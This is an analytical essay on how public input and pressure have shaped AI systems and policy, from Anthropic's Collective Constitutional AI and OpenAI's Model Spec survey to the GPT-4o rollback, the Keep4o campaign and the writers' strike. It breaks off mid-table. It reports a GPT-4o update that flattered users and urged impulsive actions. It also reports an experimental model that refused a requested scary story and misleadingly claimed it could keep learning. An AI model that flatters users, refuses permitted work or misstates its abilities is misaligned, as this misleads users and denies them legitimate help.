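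Van der Does and Jacquet, in *Small scale deliberation and mass democracy*, reviewed 60 studies of panels' long-term effects on participants and their effects on people who did not take part. They found that the evidence for most of these effects was still tentative.

Evaluators can resolve some of the dispute by saying in advance what they expect to happen. An exercise that changes officials' attitudes has altered the technology only if those attitudes later affect a decision. Researchers can look for evidence of each step, such as a memo that cites the report or a draft that changes after a meeting. Jacquet and Van der Does recommend this approach, called process tracing, but it takes time and commissioning bodies seldom pay for it. The Scottish Government interviewed practitioners who run participation exercises, and they often did not know what had happened to the recommendations because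 their funding had never covered finding out.

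## Public input into how AI models are trained

A company that asks the public how its chatbot should behave can train the chatbot on the answer without first persuading a parliament. It can also compare the result with a version trained on its own rules. This makes AI training a good place to look for leverage, meaning the difference that public input makes to what a developer builds. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both tried it and published accounts of what they did.

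### From goals to release

A developer goes through roughly seven steps to produce a chatbot.

| Step | What the developer does | How outsiders take part |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Decides what to build, for whom, and which uses to forbid | Community groups help define the problem in many public and civic projects |
| Data | Collects text, images and other material | People whose writing is online supply much of it but have little say in its use |
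| Large-scale training | Trains the model to predict the next word across all this material | Few documented cases |
| Written rules | Writes a constitution or model specification, a statement of how the model should behave | Anthropic's 2023 experiment and OpenAI's 2025 survey |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further so that its answers fit the rules | Paid workers choose between answers |
| Testing | Checks the model's abilities, biases and dangers | Paid testers try to provoke harmful answers |
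| Release | Offers the model to customers, monitors it and updates it | Users complain, protest or leave |

The steps overlap because developers fine-tune and test a model repeatedly and keep updating it after release. Outsiders may affect several steps without deciding anything. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), which describes models released in March 2024, website owners could keep the company's web crawler off their sites. The people who had written on those sites did not have this option. Paid workers chose the better of several answers, rated answers and attacked the models to find weaknesses, and Anthropic used some of this work in training. These workers affect a model through many small judgements, but the company decides what they judge.

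*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects around the world, many of which involved people at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects that involved people |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
| Model development | 9 |

People mostly helped to choose the problem, oversee the system or judge it, and seldom helped build the model itself. Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census. The searches covered mainly English and German sources, half the projects are in North America and Europe, and well-documented projects were easier to find. The atlas also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, so it is weak evidence about the companies that train the largest models. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for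 people to influence decisions, much as the OECD left out panels that no authority had agreed to respond to, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often participation succeeds.

The low figures for training and development probably do reflect limited public participation, though, because few community groups can afford to train a large model and companies have commercial reasons to keep the work private.

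Written rules are easier to open to public input. A company can rewrite a rule and fine-tune the model again without repeating the expensive large-scale training, and it can see how the model behaves before any customer uses it. This weakens Collingridge's dilemma, because some of the effects are visible while the technology is still easy to change. However, the company can undo a change just as easily.

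### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic fine-tunes its models with a method called Constitutional AI. In the 2023 version, a model produced two answers to the same request, an AI system picked the one that better fit a written principle, and training made similar answers more likely. Anthropic's staff compiled the list of principles, called the constitution, from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

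That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, tried replacing this list with one from the public. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that they did this because a small number of developers set the values of AI models and the public has little opportunity to weigh in. The memo calls the project an experiment and doesn't promise to use the result in a product.

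For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. The sample therefore left out the people who knew least about the subject, including some who would later use chatbots.

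Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on at least 30 before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a rule couldn't satisfy, such as having the AI report illegal activity, leaving 275. Participants never discussed the statements with each other or heard from experts, so the process was closer to a survey than to a citizens' assembly.

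### How votes became rules

The organisers chose statements using a measure called group-aware consensus, because keeping those with the most votes would have let a large group outvote a small one every time. Software grouped participants who had voted alike and found two groups. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second group that agrees.

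Suppose that one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%, and that they vote on two statements.

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | All participants agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 85% | 89% | 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 |
| Statement 2 | 98% | 60% | 90.4% | 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588 |

Statement 2 has slightly more support overall, but statement 1 has a much higher score because both groups like it. The real cut-off was 0.723, so only statement 1 would have entered the constitution. A statement equally popular in both groups needed support from just over 85% of each.

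Huang and colleagues based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well. They wanted the two lists to be similar in size so that the unchanged training method would be likely to work. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off. If the company's constitution had been shorter, even less of the public's input would have been kept.

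Group-aware consensus protects minorities, but it also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly", which the public constitution included. Participants also voted on whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and on whether it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement got enough support from both groups to be included. The public constitution therefore took no position on one of the main divisions in American politics, where a company's own choice is most likely to be controversial.

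Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". An idea repeated in several rules gets more weight in training because it comes up more often. The researchers merged duplicates so that an idea wouldn't be favoured just because several people had typed it, whereas Anthropic's own list repeated some ideas many times.

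Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's 75 principles alongside the company's 58. About half of the concepts overlap. The public's list puts more emphasis on objectivity, balance and accessibility, and more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. Only Anthropic's list includes a warning against giving the impression of medical or legal expertise. About a dozen of Anthropic's principles concern an AI that might threaten humanity, seek power or protect itself, compared with a handful of the public's. Participants may have worried less about these dangers, or they may have lacked the time or information to think of them.

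### What the public's rules changed in the model

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random starting points. They could therefore measure the difference between the models directly, whereas most evaluators of public participation have to guess what would have happened without it.

| Test | Model trained on the public's rules | Model trained on Anthropic's rules |
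|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness score from human raters | 0 | 22 |
| Reliance on social stereotypes | Lower on all nine dimensions tested | Higher |

The models were equally capable and about equally helpful. The harmlessness scores use the Elo scale, on which a 22-point lead means that raters would prefer the leading model about 53 times in 100. Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent on harmlessness too, although the gap in Anthropic's favour was barely statistically significant. The fall in stereotyping is the most encouraging result. The test asks questions that don't give enough information for an answer and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. Bias fell most noticeably for disability, which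 the public's rules covered and Anthropic's didn't. But the researchers trained only one model on each list, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

On questions from American opinion surveys, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group's views, from very conservative to very liberal, than the other model's answers. The researchers think this is because the rules asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. People may want an AI that stays out of politics more than one that agrees with them.

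Some rules had effects that their supporters probably didn't intend. The public's list included "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model trained on that list refused to write a very scary story about death when a researcher asked for one. The other model wrote the story. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered "Absolutely!" and described itself as continuously improving. This was misleading because it didn't learn from its conversations. The answer may have come from a rule in favour of learning from mistakes. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing examples of what a model would do with them. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples in future and letting them deliberate.

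### One rule reaches a product

Anthropic never offered the experimental model to customers, but it added one principle from the experiment to the constitution it used for Claude 3. According to the models' technical description, the new principle was for Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and it lowered stereotype bias. Anthropic had published most of the other principles in May 2023.

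We can trace this rule back to the participants. None of the organisers' 21 opening statements mentioned disability, but three statements from participants did, including "AI should be accessible for people with disabilities". Staff merged the three into a single principle, and a version of it entered the training of a widely used product within about six months. Anthropic's own list had encouraged fair treatment in general but had nothing specific on accessibility, so the company would probably not have added the rule at that point without the experiment. The rule is an example of both uptake and leverage, and few of the panels in earlier sections have such a clear chain of evidence.

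Anthropic adopted only one of the public's 75 principles. Since about half of the public's concepts were already in its constitution, it could have adopted several dozen more. The rule it chose was cheap, uncontroversial and linked to a measured improvement. Font and colleagues found that Spanish towns were also more willing to carry out cheap proposals that didn't challenge existing policy.

The rule did not last long. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which it expects to keep revising (Fortune, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) replaced the list of short principles with a long essay that explains the company's reasoning and relies more on judgement than on rules. Disability is not among the values the essay lists for Claude to weigh in difficult cases. The nearest entries are "Equal and fair treatment of all individuals" and "Protection of vulnerable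 groups".

Anthropic may not have dropped the idea. A model that treats vulnerable people well should also accommodate disabled users, and the company says it trains Claude on some narrower guidelines that it may not publish widely. But nobody outside Anthropic can check whether those guidelines include the rule. The public contributed a sentence to a kind of document that the company stopped writing less than two years later.

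The new constitution's preface credits several Claude models and people inside and outside Anthropic, but does not mention a public process like the one in 2023. Anthropic asks current Claude models for comments on the document and hopes to develop more formal ways for them to disagree with it.

### OpenAI's survey of August 2025

OpenAI calls its written rules the Model Spec. The company had been testing ways to consult people, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that the company linked to changes in the rules.

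About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choice. They didn't read the Spec. The method avoids the problem with the "least scary" rule because participants judged what a model would actually say.

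To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings matched about 80% of the time. They matched most often on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement between people's choices and one model's reading of the Spec, a document that leaves a lot open to interpretation. It is not the share of people who approve of the Spec. OpenAI points out that the model had already been trained on human preference data, which could push its rankings towards what people like, whatever the Spec says. The result also depends on how OpenAI counted agreement. If it compared answers two at a time, random guessing would have produced 50%.

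OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants wanting the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher can't read the responses of millions of people.

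OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They sorted proposals into clarifications, where the Spec already allowed what people wanted but was badly worded, and changes of principle. They accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to a summary on the website LLMBase, one accepted change cleared up an ambiguity about political discussion, and OpenAI didn't grant two substantial requests. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individually targeted persuasion. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product development.

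Clarifications by definition give the public little influence, because they bring the wording into line with what the company already intended. OpenAI turned down or postponed the two requests that would have changed what the model does.

The position of a rule in the Spec also mattered, because the Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's platform rules come first, and neither the businesses that build on its models nor their users can override them. Instructions from businesses and users come next, followed by default behaviours that apply if nobody asks for anything else. OpenAI wrote that changes would be "less likely to be adopted the higher up the hierarchy they go". The public therefore has most influence over the defaults, which users can often change, and least over the rules that users cannot override. The defaults still matter because most people probably never change them.

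It is unclear whether the changes lasted. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Spec has changed substantially since its first version in 2024, and the company has a process for revising individual parts as it learns from real use. A later revision could therefore remove a change that participants prompted.

### Sending an AI agent instead

Both exercises took little of each participant's time, and neither gave people confidential or technical information. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf. The researchers suggest that such agents could take part in far more discussions than people have time for, including discussions of information that a company can't share with the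 public.

In the main experiment, 746 Americans divided budgets for AI safety among competing priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, they could favour limits on government surveillance or rules on consent. Each person tried three methods, each on a different topic: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the budget alone. Afterwards they rated each method.

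| Method | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Taking part directly | 7.6 |
| Sending an agent | 6.9 |
| Giving views to a single AI model | 6.1 |

Participants also rated agents as fairer than the single model, and not significantly less fair than taking part directly. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, but this figure comes from one questionnaire. On the ten-point scale in the table, agents closed a little over half of the gap.

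The experiment measured participants' perceptions, not uptake of the results, and people may be satisfied with a process that changes nothing. Google DeepMind hadn't committed to spending money according to the budgets or training a model on them, and the researchers don't report that anyone adopted the results. The other members of each discussion were also AI agents playing invented people, so we can't tell from the study how a group of real people would feel about a compromise their agents had negotiated. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare sending an agent with talking to other humans.

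A separate experiment with nearly 6,000 simulated discussions found that an agent's influence depended partly on things unrelated to the strength of its case. Agents told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers pulled the group's budget further towards their own side. So did agents that spoke later and agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a real process, people who knew these tricks or could pay for a better model would have an advantage. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

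### Who has the final say

The main complaint about these efforts is that developers ask the public for advice and then decide for themselves. Mushkani summarises a long-standing criticism that participatory AI can become "validation theater" when communities lend a project legitimacy without influencing its decisions. Both companies' exercises are open to this criticism. Anthropic chose which of the public's principles to adopt. OpenAI staff picked the requests, produced the possible answers, chose the model that interpreted the Spec and reviewed the proposals. Participants never saw the final changes, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not seem legitimate.

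Critics can also object that the question was narrow. Both companies asked how a model should answer, but not whether to build a more powerful one, what data to use or when to release it. These decisions probably affect the public more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could distract people from such choices. EPSRC's healthcare dialogue was similarly limited, because lay people ranked topics from a list that experts had drawn up.

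Developers give several reasons for keeping control. The most persuasive is that participants can't see some of the effects of what they approve. Someone who ranks four answers to a request for a campaign message is judging one message, while OpenAI has to consider what happens if a political organisation asks for ten million, each written for a particular voter. The participants' approval of tailored political content is therefore weak evidence that the public would accept its consequences. But their limited view is also a reason to tell them about the consequences and ask again. The Korean citizens who decided the future of two nuclear reactors had a month to study the arguments, whereas OpenAI's participants saw each request on its own.

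Companies also know things that outsiders don't. Askell and Carlsmith argue that Anthropic sees patterns across many conversations, new risks and legal constraints that a single exchange wouldn't reveal. They offer this as a reason for Claude to follow the company's detailed guidelines, but the argument also applies to public panels. Outsiders would find it hard to evaluate because the company holds the evidence.

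Safety is another reason. Training is imperfect and may give a model bad values that nobody intended, so Anthropic wants to be able to correct or stop it. If users, business customers and Anthropic disagree about safety, the constitution gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes "the final say". Someone does need clear authority to switch off a faulty model, but this argument is about correcting a model that already exists. Outsiders could still help decide beforehand what counts as a fault.

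Askell and Carlsmith write that a fully obedient AI would be dangerous because its good behaviour would depend on the good intentions of those in charge, including Anthropic. Their safeguards are to give Claude values of its own, maintain internal checks at the company, and follow government regulation. Unlike a panel of citizens, which can only advise, a regulator can therefore compel Anthropic to change how it trains Claude.

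OpenAI's survey gives the company better information about what people want, but it doesn't give the public control, because OpenAI can reject any result and is most likely to do so for its most important rules. It falls short of the company's stated aim for collective alignment, which is to help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour.

There is a reasonable case against binding a developer to the public's answers too soon. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the 2026 document, Zvi argues that it is far too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because circumstances will change quickly and public debate has barely begun. The 2023 experiment supports this. If Anthropic had promised to adopt all 75 principles, its chatbot would have declined to write ghost stories, and the company would have needed the public's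 permission to fix the problem.

A developer could avoid these risks by accepting a weaker obligation. Before an exercise, it would promise to answer every recommendation and give reasons for each refusal, as the OECD advises public authorities to do. OpenAI came closer to this than Anthropic. It published the survey data and explained why it had turned down the main requests, although it didn't promise to do the same next time. Anthropic published the public's full list of principles, but the description of Claude 3 doesn't explain why the company adopted the one on disability and left out the rest.

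## Public pressure on AI systems after release

Once a company releases an AI system, people can react to what it does without an invitation from the developer. Customers can cancel subscriptions, employees can stop work, and a city council can refuse a permit. Some of these groups have changed a company's decision within days, though the changes have not always lasted.

### An update that flattered its users

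On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

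User feedback had helped cause the problem. OpenAI fine-tunes its models with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely than others. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before release also seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

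The ratings and the later complaints were about different things, since someone can enjoy each compliment and still object to a chatbot that offers little else. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Public reaction probably affected how quickly OpenAI withdrew the model more than whether it did, because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. Users showed the company that the model was breaking its own rule. OpenAI could act quickly because the old version still existed and everyone used the model through the company's servers.

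OpenAI never restored the update. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes. It said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour, and it ran its survey on the Model Spec that summer. But outsiders cannot hold the company to these promises.

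### GPT-4o removed, returned and retired

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users demanded the old model back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that complaints quickly filled a question session that Sam Altman, the chief executive, held on Reddit. The next day Altman announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o. He added that OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to offer older models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

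VentureBeat reported that within about a week, GPT-4o was back in the standard menu for all paying customers and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had learned a lesson about changing a product overnight for hundreds of millions of users.

This is an unusually clear example of public leverage over technology because the company's original plan is known. On 7 August OpenAI intended to withdraw GPT-4o, and on 8 August it reversed that decision. OpenAI (2026) later confirmed that it had acted on feedback from some paying users, who wanted more time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

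The case also shows lock-in for a technology in daily use. Unlike the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, GPT-4o already had people who depended on it, and they used their influence to keep it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 social media posts about the August removal, found that about 13% described relying on the model for work and about 27% described emotional attachment to it. Some users had spent a lot of time learning its quirks and building routines around it, and the removal made that effort worthless.

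The campaign was called Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used an AI model to sort 61,846 posts that included the campaign's hashtag on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights (a post could have two reasons). Only 2% of all posts with clear content were mainly about switching to something else.

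These posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each on average, and people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. The study therefore shows why committed supporters wanted the model, but not how many users agreed with them. There was also a case against bringing it back, since OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. The people most attached to a model are poorly placed to judge whether that attachment is good for them, but OpenAI wasn't neutral either, because it had just lost customers over the change.

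The company also limited what users had won. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, regardless of the user's choice. People who valued GPT-4o for those conversations could still select it, but could not be sure it was answering.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. People who had built their work around the model had only about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so if the figure includes ChatGPT's many free users, it understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it.

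The concession lasted six months. Wu found that the campaign posted most heavily around the February retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In August, the company had upset many customers at once, before they had time to try the replacement. By February, most had moved to newer models, so the remaining users could do less damage by leaving.

OpenAI says the August feedback directly shaped two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and led to settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only the company can know how much the feedback contributed. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The settings could outlast any single model, so they are a more durable result than the return of GPT-4o.

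Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface after February, but the remaining listed versions will shut down on 14 January 2027. The company gave three months' notice, although it says it usually gives at least six months for generally available models.

### The writers' strike

Hollywood's screenwriters won terms that have lasted longer, but they had to strike for almost five months. In its 2023 contract talks with the major studios, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) wanted to regulate AI before the studios came to rely on it. A WGA bargaining sheet dated 1 May lists this among fifteen demands still in dispute (WGA, 2023). The studios rejected the demand and offered annual meetings about advances in technology.

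The strike began the next day. In its announcement, the guild told members to exert "the maximum leverage possible" by withholding their labour (WGA, 2023). The strike lasted 148 days, according to the Associated Press (Coyle, 2023). The table compares the guild's three AI demands with the terms it won, as described in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Demand in May 2023 | 2023 contract | Change in 2026 |
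|---|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | AI doesn't count as a writer. Studios can't require writers to use it, and must disclose any AI-generated material they hand over | Kept |
| Studios can't use AI text as source material | A studio can't use unpublished AI text to reduce a writer's pay or credit | Kept |
| Studios can't train AI on writers' scripts | No ban, but the guild keeps the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it | Studios must tell the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system |

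The first two terms reduce the studios' financial incentive to use AI. If a studio generates a screenplay and hires someone to fix it, the contract requires the studio to treat that person as the screenplay's first writer, instead of paying the lower fee for a rewrite. The studio can still generate the text, but it saves much less money by doing so.

The strike probably caused this change, since the studios had offered only meetings the day before it began. But the AI terms may have been among the cheaper concessions. The two sides were far apart on pay, with the guild valuing its proposals at $429 million a year and the studios offering $86 million. The studios were also not yet using AI to write scripts on any scale. The actors' union had joined the strike by July, which added to the pressure.

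The AI terms survived the next round of bargaining. Before the 2026 talks, guild negotiators said the protections had "held up" and studios were not trying to replace writers with AI, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*. This is encouraging, but studios may also have had little wish to break the rules so far.

This time the two sides agreed within weeks (Fortune, 2026), without a strike. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). It runs until 1 May 2030.

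The Writers Guild of America (WGA) wanted payment for writers whose scripts are used to train AI, but it got less than that. According to the guild's summary of its contract, a studio must give written notice when it licenses scripts for this purpose, and the guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any pay for writers. The summary mentions no requirement that the studio pay. The guild's main aim in 2026 was to rescue its health fund, for which it secured at least $321 million, and that priority may have left it with less bargaining power on AI.

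The writers' terms have a permanent organisation to defend them, unlike the recommendations of a citizens' panel. The guild asks members to report how studios use AI, can take contract disputes to arbitrators, and will bargain again in 2030. The terms could disappear then if better AI has made writers easier to replace, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

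People who depend on a public service cannot cancel it or go on strike. Amsterdam's city government developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for staff to investigate for errors or fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city tried to build the model responsibly. Officials tested it for bias, adjusted it when it wrongly flagged too many migrants, and consulted the city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients.

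The council objected to the project because its members feared discrimination and doubted that the city should use an algorithm to look for suspects among people who needed help. The city still tested the model on real applications in 2023.

In the pilot, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also returned in a different form, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. The city ended the pilot that November.

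The benefit recipients got the outcome they wanted, but the test results explain it better than their objection does. The city already knew about the objection when it started the pilot, and it ended the pilot only after the model failed. If Smart Check had worked, officials would probably have kept it. Ending it for poor performance also didn't address the council's main complaint, that the system treated applicants as possible fraudsters, because a more accurate model would still do that. Critics may have made it easier for the city to admit failure, but that is a much smaller effect than stopping the project.

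### Schools

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI. Education Week reported that New York City had banned it in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Voters in Los Angeles elect the school board, and New York's mayor appoints the head of the city's schools, so officials in both places have reason to listen to worried parents. But parents' pressure may not have caused the restrictions, since teachers and officials also had concerns.

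It is too early to tell whether these limits will last, and New York has reversed itself before. In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the city's education department blocked it on school networks and devices. The head of the school system dropped that policy in May. The new ban follows several years of experience with the technology, so it may last longer.

A district can control lessons, school accounts and school devices, but not a student's phone at home, and an AI company can comply without changing its product. However, the districts are large customers, and a company that wanted their business back might offer a version that meets their conditions.

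### Data centres

AI companies need very large data centers, which require land, electricity and often water. This gives influence to people who may never use the product. Two widely quoted counts of blocked and delayed projects come from Data Center Watch, run by the security firm 10a Labs, and Heatmap Pro. Both belong to companies that sell risk information, so individual cases are more reliable evidence of what opponents achieve.

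Residents of Tucson, Arizona, opposed a large data centre called Project Blue, mainly because of the water and electricity it would use in a desert city. On 6 August 2025, within about two months of the project becoming widely known, the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, a step the developer needed to get city water. But the developer kept the same site under the county's authority and switched to a cooling system that would use far less water, according to Arizona Luminaria, a local news site.

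Tucson's opponents changed the design without stopping construction. This resembles the mosquito trial in the Florida Keys, where a local refusal also ended in a redesign. Tucson's redesign was a more direct result of the protest because it addressed one of the main complaints, though not the demand for electricity.

A refusal can also send a project to another town that wants the tax revenue. Opponents have the most influence where a developer has few other places with enough electricity. A single council can do little to slow the industry.

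### Published weights and internal models

All of this pressure depends on someone who can still change the system and who needs something from the people complaining. OpenAI needed subscribers, and the studios needed scripts. Pressure is largely ineffective when nobody can still change the system, or when those who can need nothing from the people complaining.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator who pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back its flattering GPT-4o update if people had been running it themselves. Users could still complain, and the developer could publish a better version, but nobody would have to adopt it.

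The Keep4o campaigners want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that it can never take the model away again. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a supporter's proposal, posted on 7 October, for OpenAI to release the weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. Under this proposal, OpenAI would not have to keep running the model.

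Releasing GPT-4o's weights would give its users permanent access, whatever OpenAI decided, but everyone else would lose influence over the model. If researchers later showed that it harmed some of the people attached to it, OpenAI could no longer correct it, reroute sensitive conversations or switch it off. The case for release is stronger for an old model than for a new one, because an old model's behaviour is well known and its abilities are modest by current standards, but the public would still give up later control over it.

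When a company keeps a model for its own use, customers can't cancel it or notice changes in its behaviour. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees believed their strongest models were not safe to release. Holding a model back would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it would also remove the kind of scrutiny that exposed the flattering update within a weekend. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

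The writers' contract has a similar gap. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis, the 2026 notice requirement covers scripts that a studio licenses to third parties to train a publicly available commercial system. A studio that trained a private tool on scripts it already owned would apparently not have to notify the guild under that clause, although the guild could still argue that the training itself was forbidden.

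Local authorities keep some influence over internal models, because a company needs data centres to train and run them even if it doesn't sell access. But a town council deciding whether to approve a data centre considers noise, water and power, and has no say over what the computers will do. The company's employees are better placed, since they know what the models can do and the company needs their work. They can stop work, as the screenwriters did, but most of them have no union, and an employer can dismiss people who speak to outsiders. For everyone else, influence over internal models depends on laws that require developers to disclose them or submit them to outside checks.

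## Public input into AI policy: assemblies, consultations and votes

A government can require an AI company to do things that customers and employees cannot make it do, such as check who is paying for an advertisement or admit outside auditors. Members of the public who help to write such rules could therefore affect systems they never use. Whether they do seems to depend mostly on how closely the exercise is tied to a decision. In Taiwan, people deliberated while ministries were drafting a law. A Belgian panel met after the EU had settled its main AI law, and a Swiss university asked for people's views when no official decision depended on them.

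### Taiwan: an assembly and an anti-fraud law

In 2023, criminals used the names of well-known people to advertise fake investments on Taiwanese social media. Taipei Times (2024) reported that an opposition legislator complained fraud cases had risen about 30% in a year, to about 38,000, and blamed the Ministry of Digital Affairs for failing to curb them.

On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberative poll, the format South Korea had used for its two reactors. The ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes the process. The organisers sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen people through the government's official number and received 1,760 valid replies. They selected participants by gender, age and region, and 447 people spent an afternoon in 44 small groups, where software run by Stanford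 University divided the speaking time. The groups discussed whether large platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them, and how platforms should use AI against false information.

The sample was less representative of the population than the organisers intended. About 88% of participants had a degree, and 93% used a computer or the internet for work, compared with a target of 54%. The organisers weighted the results by gender, age and region, but not by education.

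After deliberating, about 86% of participants wanted heavy fines for platforms whose misuse of AI spread false information, and almost 90% wanted platforms to label AI-generated content. Both figures had been slightly higher before the discussion, so the assembly confirmed support that already existed. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, later said that more than 85% were happy with a package of three ideas and the rest could live with it, "so, it became law". The ministry's report shows less agreement, because it counts everyone outside the majority on each question as neutral or opposed. In another talk, Tang described the process as "from broad listening to law in two months".

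| Date | Step |
|---|---|
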